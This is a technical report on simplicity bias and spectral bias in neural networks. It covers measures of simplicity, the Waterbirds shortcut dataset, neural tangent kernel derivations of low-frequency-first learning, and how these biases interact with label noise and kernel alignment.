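# Simplicity bias and spectral bias in neural networks, and where they mislead

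## The two biases and the several meanings of "simple"

Artificial neural networks are the adjustable mathematical functions behind most present-day machine learning. A large network can fit almost any pattern in its training data, even random labels, but training usually produces a fairly simple function. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions and to rely on simple features of their inputs. Spectral bias is the narrower tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of their target before the rapidly varying ones during training. Researchers use both biases to explain why networks predict well on new examples, and also to explain a common failure in which a network relies on an easy cue that stops working once conditions change.

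Both explanations rely heavily on the word "simple". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions of it from the literature and finds no consensus among them.

### Networks, losses and training

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums them, adds an adjustable constant, and passes each sum through an activation function. One widely used activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: σ(u) = max(0, u). Without a nonlinear activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) points out that a ReLU network is a continuous function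 that divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a different linear function on each.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes how the loss on a small batch of examples would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The procedure never refers directly to inputs outside the training set.

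Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that read seven bits and answer 0 or 1. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, and the training set contained the correct answers for 64 of them. The answer to each of the other 64 could be 0 or 1, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Trained networks did far better than that when the target was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. Something besides the data must therefore narrow the choice, and this is called inductive bias. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs, so a bias towards simple functions helps only when the targets tend to be simple.

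Much of the evidence comes from three standard image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that classical image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR, suit the inductive biases of ReLU networks extremely well. Results on these datasets therefore probably overstate the benefits of simplicity.

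### The frequency of a function and the frequency in a picture

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves. As z goes from 0 to 1, the wave sin(2πkz) completes k cycles, and k is its frequency. A low-frequency function changes gradually as its input changes, while a high-frequency one rises and falls over short distances.

An image input is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, or 784 axes for MNIST. A wave over that space assigns a number to each whole picture. Rahaman and colleagues used sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values, roughly the overall brightness. If k is large, two pictures that differ only slightly in brightness get quite different values.

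Spatial frequency, the more familiar notion, is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next in a single picture. Fine stripes have a high spatial frequency and a cloudless sky has a low one. A function can have a low frequency when its input pictures have a high spatial frequency, or the reverse. A function that returns a picture's average brightness varies gently, even when the picture is a fine checkerboard. A function that switches its label every time a blank grey card gets one shade lighter has a very high frequency, although none of the cards has any detail.

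In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) distinguish function frequency from image frequency and test how they interact. They mixed into the training labels a wave that runs along a chosen direction in image space. Because that direction is itself an image, they could vary the frequency of the wave (function frequency) independently of the frequency of the image (image frequency). CIFAR-10 networks learned the wave most readily along the low image frequencies common in natural photographs. The two kinds of frequency are therefore distinct but linked through the data. Indirect methods like this are the only practical ones for images, since nobody can sample a function of thousands of pixels densely enough to compute its Fourier transform.

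*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "frequency bias" to the waves inside an input sequence, such as a record of electricity demand. In this report, spectral bias always concerns the function from inputs to outputs.

### Three claims under one name

The idea of simplicity bias took shape over about three years. Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers had shown that networks can fit pure noise, and Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks treat real data the same way. They replaced some of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, which suggests that it learned the real patterns first and memorized the noise afterwards. Valle Pérez,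 Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks before training, with randomly drawn weights. Rahaman and colleagues then described a bias towards low-frequency functions and named it spectral bias. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and co-workers found that networks trained with SGD begin with something close to a linear function and add complexity later. Up to this point, researchers had used simplicity bias to explain why networks succeed. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, wrote that the notion of a simple model "remains vague", built datasets in which they controlled the complexity of each feature, and argued that the same bias could account for several well-known failures.

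These papers support claims that differ in content and call for different evidence.

The claim about random networks is that most settings of the weights compute simple functions. It involves no training or data, and one can test it by drawing weights at random many times and recording which functions the network computes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines simplicity bias this way, as a preference that exists even before training.

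The claim about learning order is that a network fits simple functions earlier in training than complex ones. Spectral bias is the version of this claim that measures simplicity by frequency. The evidence comes from examining networks at several points during training. The claim does not imply anything about the function a network has learned by the end. For example, the networks that Arpit and colleagues trained learned simple patterns first and later memorized random labels.

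The claim about reliance is about which features the trained network uses. Shah and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must tell white swans from bears. Colour gives the right answer except on polar bears, while shape is almost perfectly reliable but takes a more complex rule to extract. To find out which features a network uses, they shuffle one feature across the examples, so that it no longer carries information about the label, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls to chance when colour is shuffled and doesn't change when shape is shuffled, the network relies on colour alone, which is called extreme simplicity bias.

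None of the three claims entails another. If a network learns colour first and adds shape later, for example, the claim about order holds but the claim about exclusive reliance fails. The claims could plausibly be linked. If simple functions take up most of the space of weights, SGD may be more likely to find one. A feature learned early may also lower the loss so much that little remains to drive the learning of other features. But these links are further hypotheses, and evidence for one claim is too often cited as evidence for all three.

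### Measures of simplicity, and a function that divides them

Six measures of simplicity recur in this literature. One is frequency. *Neural Redshift* (2024) evaluates a network on a grid of inputs and counts it as complex if its high-frequency coefficients are large.

Shah and colleagues instead define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. If two classes alternate along a line in k bands, the boundary needs k − 1 pieces. The definition is exact, but Paren observes that it is hard to apply outside toy datasets.

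Polynomial degree measures how strongly a function bends. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a sum of polynomials of rising degree to a network's output along the straight line between two data points. If c_k is the coefficient of the degree-k term, their normalized "effective degree" is Σ|c_k|·k / Σ|c_k|, averaged over many pairs of points. Across 27 training configurations of an image network on CIFAR-10, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy more closely than did sharpness, an older measure of how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Functions of bits have a degree in a more direct sense. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, every such function is a weighted sum of products of bits, and a term's degree is the number of bits in its product. For these functions, *Unlearnable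 phases of matter* (2026) treats simplicity bias as a preference for low-degree terms.

Sensitivity measures how easily small changes to the input flip the output. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) defines a function's sensitivity at an input as the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For images, Arpit and colleagues used a related measure, the share of data points that have a differently classified point within an imperceptibly small distance.

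The two remaining measures come from information theory. For compressed length, Valle Pérez and colleagues write down a function's answers to all possible inputs, in numerical order, as one long string of bits, and apply a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which saves space by spotting repeated chunks. Description length is the ideal that compression approximates. In its pure form, Kolmogorov complexity, it is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, a quantity that no algorithm can calculate in general. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a two-part version that adds the bits needed to state a model p to the bits needed to state the labels with its help:

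L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

A crude rule is short to state, but each mistake it makes adds to the total description length, so the best choice under this measure can change as the data grow.

For many functions the measures roughly agree. Parity, the function that says whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd, splits them badly. Here is how it fares on seven bits:

| Measure | Parity of seven bits | Verdict |
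|---|---|---|
| Frequency | the answer alternates with every added one | as complex as possible |
| Polynomial degree | a single product of all seven bits | as complex as possible |
| Sensitivity | any flip, at any input, changes the answer | as complex as possible |
| Compressed length | few repeated chunks for Lempel–Ziv to use | complex |
| Linear pieces | seven parallel cuts suffice, one between each count of ones and the next | moderate |
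| Description length | "add the bits and keep the last binary digit" | very simple |

Compressed length is supposed to stand in for the measure in the last row, but the two disagree on parity. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) gives parity a Lempel–Ziv score of 45 and classes it as highly complex. Yet a very short rule generates parity's string of outputs, which begins 0110100110010110: each doubling appends a copy of everything so far with zeros and ones exchanged. A search for verbatim repeats will not find this rule in a short string. Parity on a subset of the input bits also has a short description, because naming the relevant subset of d bits takes at most d further bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary function of d bits takes 2^d.

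Ordinary networks generalize poorly on parity, even though a short program can compute it, so they do not favour every function that has a short program. This is consistent with the theoretical bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on, because the bound only caps the probability of complex functions and does not imply that every simple function is probable. Networks favour something closer to low sensitivity and low degree, which for many functions coincide with a short description.

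It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Paren expects the measures to correlate strongly outside carefully constructed cases, and Valle Pérez and colleagues did find correlations, though the measures differed in which regularities they could detect. But they compared the measures on functions drawn from random networks, which are unlikely to include many parities, so the agreement may partly reflect the sample.

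### Waterbirds

The running example is a dataset of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water backgrounds show ocean or lake, the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest, and 95% of each kind of bird in the training set appears on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

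A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label, and these pictures have two obvious ones. The bird's appearance is a core feature, which still predicts the label when conditions change. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a network is given later, such as the even split here. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, about 95% for the background. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

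Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training picture correctly. On test data with the training proportions, it scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The network did not rely on the background alone, since it would then have got every mismatched picture wrong and scored zero on that group. The few mismatched training pictures make a large difference. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for standard training on the full set and 33.4% for training without them, when bird and background agree in every example.

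*Agree to Disagree* (2022) attributes the overuse of the background to simplicity bias. That is a reasonable guess, but these accuracies cannot establish it. With only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, a network might do badly on that group even if the background were no simpler than the bird.

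## Why low frequencies are learned first

Of the claims about learning order, the claim that networks learn low frequencies first has the most developed theory. For very wide networks, a short calculation gives how fast training removes each part of the error, and experiments agree with it fairly well. The calculation also shows that the order depends on the network's design and the data's layout, so some low frequencies can be harder to learn than much higher ones.

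### Ten sine waves at once

Rahaman and colleagues tested the order in which a network learns frequencies. Their target was a function of a single number between 0 and 1, the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, each shifted sideways by a random amount. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on the target's values at 200 equally spaced points for 80,000 steps. Each step used all 200 points, so random batches could not have caused the order. Every 100 steps they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared the strength of each wave with its strength in the target. Over ten runs with different random shifts, the low frequencies reached full strength before the high ones.

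Amplitude could have changed this order, because fitting a larger wave reduces the squared loss more. Rahaman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. Fitting the highest-frequency wave now reduced the loss 100 times as much as fitting the lowest-frequency one, but the network still learned the low frequencies first.

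Rahaman and colleagues also tested how well a trained network retains each frequency when its weights change. After training on waves of frequency 10 to 50, they moved the weights a set distance in a random direction, took the Fourier transform again, and averaged the results over 100 directions. As the distance grew, the high frequencies faded first. They conclude that a network can produce high frequencies only if its weights are finely tuned to one another, and that the settings that produce them therefore fill a small part of the space of weights.

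Networks learn low frequencies first in other setups too. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018) independently reported this order for synthetic and real data, and for several network structures, activation functions and training algorithms. A follow-up, *Frequency Principle* (2019), found it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in VGG16, a deep image network, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found it in more modern classifiers, including ones for ImageNet. According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), it also appears under L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which use an estimate of the loss's curvature as well as its slope. But not every method that fits by small corrections starts with low frequencies, since the standard iterative solvers of numerical linear algebra tend to work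 in the opposite order.

Rahaman and colleagues offer an explanation based on the piecewise linear output of ReLU networks. The strength of the output's component at frequency k must fall at least as fast as 1/k² when k is large. This limit depends on the size of the weights, which can grow only gradually during training, so strong high-frequency components have to come late. In their experiments, the weights of each layer did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. But the limit does not determine how long a network takes to fit a frequency. Calculating that requires following the error from one training step to the next.

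### From one training step to exponential decay

Let f(x) be the network's output at the input x, and e(x) the error there, meaning the output minus the correct value. The squared loss is half the sum of e(x_j)² over the training inputs x_j. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output, a list that records how much f(x) would change per unit change in each weight. Gradient descent with learning rate η then shifts the weights by

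−η Σ_j e(x_j) g(x_j)

This shift changes the output at every input. To a good approximation for small steps, the change at an input x is the product of each weight's shift with that weight's effect on f(x), summed over all the weights:

change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ_j K(x, x_j) e(x_j), where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and co-workers introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. If K(x, x′) is large, the same weights influence both outputs in the same direction, so correcting an error at x′ also moves the output at x.

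Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, work with a case in which the kernel has a simple formula. The network has two layers, training adjusts only the first, and every input is a list of numbers of total length 1, in other words a point on a circle or sphere. When the first layer is infinitely wide, and φ is the angle between two inputs,

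K(x, x′) = cos φ · (π − φ) / 2π

The second factor is the probability that a ReLU unit with random weights gives a nonzero output at both inputs. Nearby inputs share many active units and so influence each other strongly.

The correct values do not change during training, so any change in the output is an equal change in the error. If the vector e_t lists the errors on all training inputs after t steps, and the matrix K lists the kernel's value for every pair of them, then

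e_{t+1} = (I − ηK) e_t

where I is the identity matrix. Each error now depends on all the others, which makes the equation hard to read. It becomes simple if one splits the error into patterns that the matrix only rescales. Such a pattern v_i satisfies K v_i = λ_i v_i. Considered over all possible inputs, it is an eigenfunction of the kernel, and the scale factor λ_i is its eigenvalue. Any error on the training set is a sum of these patterns, and the amount c_i of each one evolves independently of the rest:

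c_i(t) = (1 − ηλ_i)^t c_i(0) ≈ exp(−ηλ_i t) c_i(0)

Shrinking a pattern to a fraction δ of its initial size therefore takes about ln(1/δ)/(ηλ_i) steps, so a pattern with half the eigenvalue takes twice as many.

Multiplying an error by K replaces its value at each training point with a weighted sum over all the training points, in which near neighbours count most. A slow wave has almost the same value at neighbouring points, so the terms add up, while the adjacent peaks and troughs of a fast wave largely cancel. This is why slow waves have the large eigenvalues. If the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle, sines and cosines are exact eigenfunctions, because the kernel depends only on the angle between two points. On other data the eigenfunctions need not be waves, and a shortcut feature such as the background in Waterbirds could closely match one with a large eigenvalue.

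### What the derivation assumes

The main assumption is that the kernel K stays the same during training. The gradient g depends on the weights, so the kernel generally changes when they do. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little that this change can be ignored. This is called lazy training. The theorem that Basri and colleagues build on requires a width that grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of training points. For the 1,001 points in their experiments, that power is about 10^21, while their two-layer networks on the circle had 4,000 hidden units.

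Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that a network can learn the parts of the target with large eigenvalues even if it is too narrow to fit the rest. Up to a small remainder, each step multiplies the error in those parts by at most 1 − λ, where λ is the smallest of their eigenvalues. The result holds for any target and any distribution of inputs on a sphere, but it still concerns the lazy regime, and the paper acknowledges the usual limits of such results. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) explain in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that in networks of ordinary width the kernel can evolve as the network forms new internal features, and that the ratio of depth to width governs how far these networks depart from the infinitely wide case.

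The other assumptions are a squared loss, small steps of plain gradient descent and, for the link between eigenfunctions and waves, evenly spread data. Rahaman and colleagues trained the networks in their sine experiment with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight separately, so the equations above describe their runs only loosely.

### Frequencies 4 and 14 on a circle

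For a two-layer network without bias terms, Basri and colleagues derive an exact eigenvalue for each even frequency k on the circle. (Bias terms are the adjustable constants in each layer, and have nothing to do with spectral bias.) The formula is

λ_k = 2(k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²)

For k = 4 this gives 2 · 17 / (π² · 225), or about 0.0153. For k = 14 it gives 2 · 197 / (π² · 38,025), or about 0.00105. The eigenvalue for k = 4 is 14.6 times the one for k = 14, so a wave of frequency 14 should take about 15 times as many steps as one of frequency 4 to reach the same relative error. When the error on the frequency-4 wave has fallen to 5% of its initial size, the error on the frequency-14 wave is still at 81%. Stopping there would leave most of the frequency-14 wave out of the network's function, which helps if that wave is label noise but hurts if it is fine detail. By the time the error on the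 frequency-14 wave also reaches 5%, the error on the frequency-4 wave is down to about 10^−19 of its initial size.

For large k the formula shrinks like 1/k², so the time to learn a wave should grow with the square of its frequency. To test this, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one frequency at a time and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, until the error fell to 5% of its original value. They then estimated the exponent p for which this time grows as k^p. For two-layer networks, p was 2.15 without bias terms and 1.94 with them. For deeper networks, it was 1.94 with five hidden layers and 2.11 with ten hidden layers and connections that skip layers. For a deep classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it was 2.34.

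The deep networks lie well outside the theory, so their agreement with the predicted exponent of 2 is the most informative part of this result. The agreement covers only how learning time grows with frequency, because Basri and colleagues multiplied each predicted curve by a constant to fit the measurements. The lowest frequencies also took slightly longer than predicted. In a separate illustration of spectral bias, they train a network on a sum of frequencies 4 and 14, and it matches the slow wave after 50 epochs and the full function after about 22,000. This ratio of 440 does not test the predicted 14.6, because it compares one component with the whole function and they give no error threshold for either.

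Cao and colleagues tracked several frequency components during a single training run. Their inputs were points on a sphere in ten dimensions, where spherical harmonics replace sine waves and a harmonic's degree corresponds to frequency. The target combined harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, and the network had 4,096 hidden units. It learned the degrees in ascending order, even when the higher ones had larger amplitudes. The errors fell along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, as expected for exponential decay.

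The gap in learning time between low and high frequencies widens with the number of dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues found that training time grows as frequency raised to a power between 2.74 and 3.13, close to the 3 that their theory predicts. For spheres of much higher dimension d, Cao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the eigenvalues of even degrees that falls by a factor of about d with each added degree. Learning also needs more data in higher dimensions, because the number of independent harmonics grows rapidly. With as many dimensions as an MNIST image has pixels, there are 307,719 harmonics of degree 2, and a network needs at least that many training examples to determine them all.

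### When a low frequency is the hard one

The formula for the circle covers only even frequencies because the odd ones from 3 upwards have an eigenvalue of zero. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms cannot represent them at all, however long it trains. This follows from splitting the activation function in two:

max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2

For a unit without a bias term, u is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, so on the circle the first half is a wave of frequency 1. The second half has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. A sum of many such units can therefore contain only frequency 1 and even frequencies.

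Basri and colleagues fitted a network with 2,000 hidden units to 51 points from a wave of frequency 3, keeping the first layer at its random values and optimizing only the second. The network passed through every point by combining even frequencies, but was badly wrong between the points. The same procedure worked for a wave of frequency 4. When they trained such networks by gradient descent, the error on odd frequencies hardly fell. A network of this design therefore learns frequency 14 slowly but cannot learn frequency 3, which confirms that the eigenvalue sets the order of learning and that frequency matters only through its effect on the eigenvalue.

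Bias terms repair the defect. They halve the eigenvalues of the even frequencies from 2 upwards, which leaves the ratio between 4 and 14 unchanged, and give each odd frequency from 3 upwards an eigenvalue of 1/(π²k²). The formulas of Basri and colleagues yield these values:

| Frequency | Eigenvalue without bias terms | Eigenvalue with bias terms | Time to learn with bias terms (frequency 1 = 1) |
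|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.0563 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0113 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.0153 | 0.0077 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0041 | 56 |
| 14 | 0.00105 | 0.00052 | 431 |

The theorem concerns two-layer networks whose inputs all have the same length, so this exception matters mainly for what it reveals about the cause.

### Activation functions and starting weights

Changing the activation function can remove this order. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. Their analysis places the units at n evenly spaced points on a line and trains only their output weights. For ReLU units, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, and the patterns with small eigenvalues oscillate rapidly. For Hat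 units of matching width, the ratio stays bounded as n grows.

The difference comes from how much the units overlap. Two ReLU units whose kinks lie side by side have almost identical outputs over most of the line, so a ReLU network can build a narrow bump only from large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. A Hat unit is already a narrow bump and overlaps only with its neighbours.

Hong and colleagues trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on a sum of three sine waves. The networks learned the lowest frequencies first with ReLU and with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, but not with Hat. On the ten-wave task of Rahaman and colleagues, the loss of a ReLU network was still about 10^−3 after 80,000 epochs, while Hat networks reached 10^−22 after 800. These comparisons do not isolate the activation function, because the Hat networks also had larger starting weights and, on the ten-wave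 task, different learning rates. Larger starting weights make each bump narrower, which helps the network fit high frequencies. The results still show that not every network trained by gradient descent learns low frequencies first.

The ranking of the common activation functions is less clear. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), which applies spectral bias to problems in physics, describes the bias as weaker for ReLU and its relatives because their kinks let a network represent functions that are not smooth. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, however, ReLU networks showed a clear bias, which grew stronger in wider networks. Networks with a sine activation showed the bias too, although one might expect sine to favour high frequencies.

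The choice of random starting weights also helps determine which patterns a deep network learns quickly, because in the lazy regime those weights fix the kernel throughout training. Combette and colleagues prove that in very deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, the similarity between two inputs can persist through unlimited depth only at one combination of the variances from which the weights and bias terms are drawn. At that combination, the kernel for two inputs is proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to them.

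### The layout of the data

The sum in the training equation runs over the training inputs, so a region with three times as many inputs as another contributes three times as many corrections, and errors there should shrink faster. Uneven data also means that waves are no longer exact eigenfunctions. To test whether networks still learn low frequencies first on such data, Cao and colleagues put three quarters of the inputs on one half of the sphere and one quarter on the other. In further tests, they drew the inputs from a lopsided bell-shaped distribution and from a mixture of three such distributions. The networks still learned the low degrees faster in every case. These distributions were only moderately uneven, so the tests don't show what happens on data as clustered as photographs.

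The shape of the data can have a larger effect. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with L petals. A position z along the curve, from 0 to 1, corresponds to a point at distance

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

from the centre. They defined the target as a sum of waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200, and gave the network only the two coordinates of each point. With L = 0 the curve is a circle and the usual bias appears. As they added petals, the network learned the high frequencies more easily and the bias weakened. In a second test the network had to predict whether a single wave was above or below a threshold, and again its accuracy rose with the number of petals.

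Suppose the data lie on a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals, and the target is each point's distance from the centre. The target rises and falls 20 times along the curve, but in the plane, distance simply increases outwards. A network can therefore fit the target with a function that varies slowly across its input space. Spectral bias concerns frequency in input space, so a target that oscillates rapidly along the data may still be easy to learn if the data are folded suitably in that space.

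### General conditions for the order

*General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) gives conditions under which low frequencies are learned first. It studies models that add up fixed functions and train only their coefficients. Networks in the lazy regime behave much like these models, but networks whose internal features change during training do not, and Wang and Gu leave that case to future work.

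In Wang and Gu's simplest example, the fixed functions are sines and cosines of equal size, so every eigenvalue is the same and no frequency is learned first. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 1% of the remaining error at every frequency. If the functions shrink as their frequency rises, the eigenvalues shrink too, and low frequencies are learned first. By the same arithmetic, functions that grew with frequency would reverse the order, although they report no experiment of this kind.

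When a single wave is instead spread over many eigenfunctions, Wang and Gu calculate an upper and a lower bound on the time each frequency takes to learn. If the upper bound for one frequency is below the lower bound for another, the first must be learned faster. They applied this test to all 496 pairs of 32 frequencies. The bounds settled the order of 206 pairs for a model built from Legendre polynomials and 317 for one built from shrinking sines and cosines. The lower frequency was faster in every settled pair. The bounds overlap for the other pairs, so the theorem does not determine their order.

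When waves are exact eigenfunctions, each decays on its own, so differences in amplitude cannot change the order in which their relative errors shrink. Otherwise, an error at one frequency feeds into the others. Wang and Gu prove that the lower frequency still settles first if the two amplitudes are comparable and certain other conditions hold, but they note that a large difference in amplitude can change the order. They tested pairs of waves with equal amplitudes, one with 19 times the frequency of the other. In the Legendre model, the higher-frequency wave took 111 steps to settle and the lower-frequency wave took 6. In the model of shrinking sines and cosines, they took 47 and 8 steps.

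Some reported exceptions depend on how progress is measured. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, compares the absolute rates at which errors change, and argues that high frequencies can converge faster for particular initial errors. Exceptions are easy to construct on that measure. In the circle example, a wave of frequency 14 that started more than 14.6 times as large as one of frequency 4 would at first lose more error per step, but it would still take just as long to reach 5% of its initial size. Zhai's decay rates for ReLU units on a sphere are unreliable, however, because they rely on nonzero coefficients at odd degrees from 3 upwards, and these coefficients are zero by the theorem of Basri and colleagues. At degree 3, the coefficient is proportional to the integral of t(5t³ − 3t)/2 from 0 to 1, which is exactly zero.

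Wang and Gu also distinguish two reasons why a model's output may lack a fast wave. The model may be learning the wave slowly, or it may be unable to represent it, as a sum of a dozen smooth polynomials cannot represent a very fast wave. In the second case, the model can reach its best possible fit quickly and still lack the wave. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* reports that a network's loss commonly levels off while a high-frequency error remains, and either reason could explain this. If a small eigenvalue is slowing the learning, longer training will eventually remove the error, but a network that cannot represent the wave needs a different design.

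## When low-frequency-first learning helps and when it hurts

Learning low frequencies first helps when the true pattern in the training labels varies slowly and the errors in the labels vary quickly. If training stops early, the network learns most of the pattern and little of the error. Learning in this order hurts when a task depends on fine detail, such as reproducing a sharp photograph or computing a rapidly oscillating wave.

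### Label noise and early stopping

Basri and colleagues randomly changed half of the labels in MNIST and trained a convolutional network on the result. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose steeply, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels, as in similar experiments by Arpit and colleagues. Early stopping, which ends training near the peak, avoids most of this drop.

Random labels have the same average power at every frequency, so much of that power is at frequencies the network learns slowly. Spectral bias therefore predicts the rise and fall in accuracy. But random labels are complex by almost any measure, so this experiment cannot show that frequency in particular is the cause.

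To test the effect of frequency, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to separate two MNIST classes after adding a wave, β sin(k‖x‖), to the labels, and measured the loss on other images with clean labels. Making the wave larger worsened the best loss the network reached when the frequency was low, but hardly affected it when the frequency was high. The loss dipped early in training, before the network had fitted the wave, and then rose. In a further experiment, they built the noise from the eigenfunctions of a standard kernel and gave more weight to those that varied more rapidly. The network matched the true labels after about 200 steps, when the validation loss was lowest. The validation images were the training images with the noise removed from their labels, so this result shows when the network fitted the noise, but not how well it handled new images.

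The decay of the error along each eigenfunction explains both results. Suppose the labels contain a true component s_i along pattern i, plus a random error with variance ν_i². If training starts from an output of zero, the share of the pattern still unlearned after t steps is r_i = exp(−ηλ_i t), and the expected squared distance from the truth is

r_i² s_i² + (1 − r_i)² ν_i²

The first term is signal the network has not yet learned, and the second is noise it has absorbed. The sum is smallest at r_i = ν_i² / (s_i² + ν_i²). If the signal has nine times the power of the noise, training should ideally stop with a tenth of the pattern unlearned. If a pattern is pure noise, the network should not learn it at all.

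Each pattern has its own best stopping time, but training stops for all of them at once. In the circle example, if training stops when the network has learned 90% of the frequency-4 wave, it has also learned 15% of the frequency-14 wave. If the frequency-14 wave is noise, the network has absorbed only about 2% of the noise's power. If the noise is at frequency 4 and the signal is at frequency 14, no stopping time works well, because the network absorbs 90% of the noise while it learns the first 15% of the signal.

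Spectral bias also affects a network's predictions where it has no data. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on points from a curve with a gap in the middle. The network filled the gap with a wave that contains almost no high frequencies. A more direct curve would have looked simpler, but it contains some high frequencies. Whether the wave is a good guess depends on the function that produced the points.

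### How well the target matches the kernel

Kernel theory turns this dependence on the target into a general condition. An infinitely wide network that gradient descent trains to zero squared error computes the same function as kernel regression, which predicts a new value from the training labels and the kernel's measure of similarity between inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate the expected error of kernel regression for any kernel and any distribution of inputs. Averaged over random training sets of P examples, the learned function contains the fraction

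Pλ_i / (Pλ_i + κ)

of the target's component along eigenfunction i. The number κ is the same for every eigenfunction and depends on P and on all the eigenvalues. When the method fits the training labels exactly, the equation for κ makes these fractions add up to P. A hundred examples thus allow the equivalent of a hundred fully learned eigenfunctions. If the eigenvalues fall steeply, nearly all of this total goes to the eigenfunctions with the largest ones.

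A network therefore needs few examples if most of the target lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues call this match task-model alignment and measure it by the cumulative power C(ρ), the share of the target's power in the first ρ eigenfunctions. If two noise-free targets are defined on the same inputs and one has a higher C(ρ) at every ρ, that target also has a lower relative error at every number of examples.

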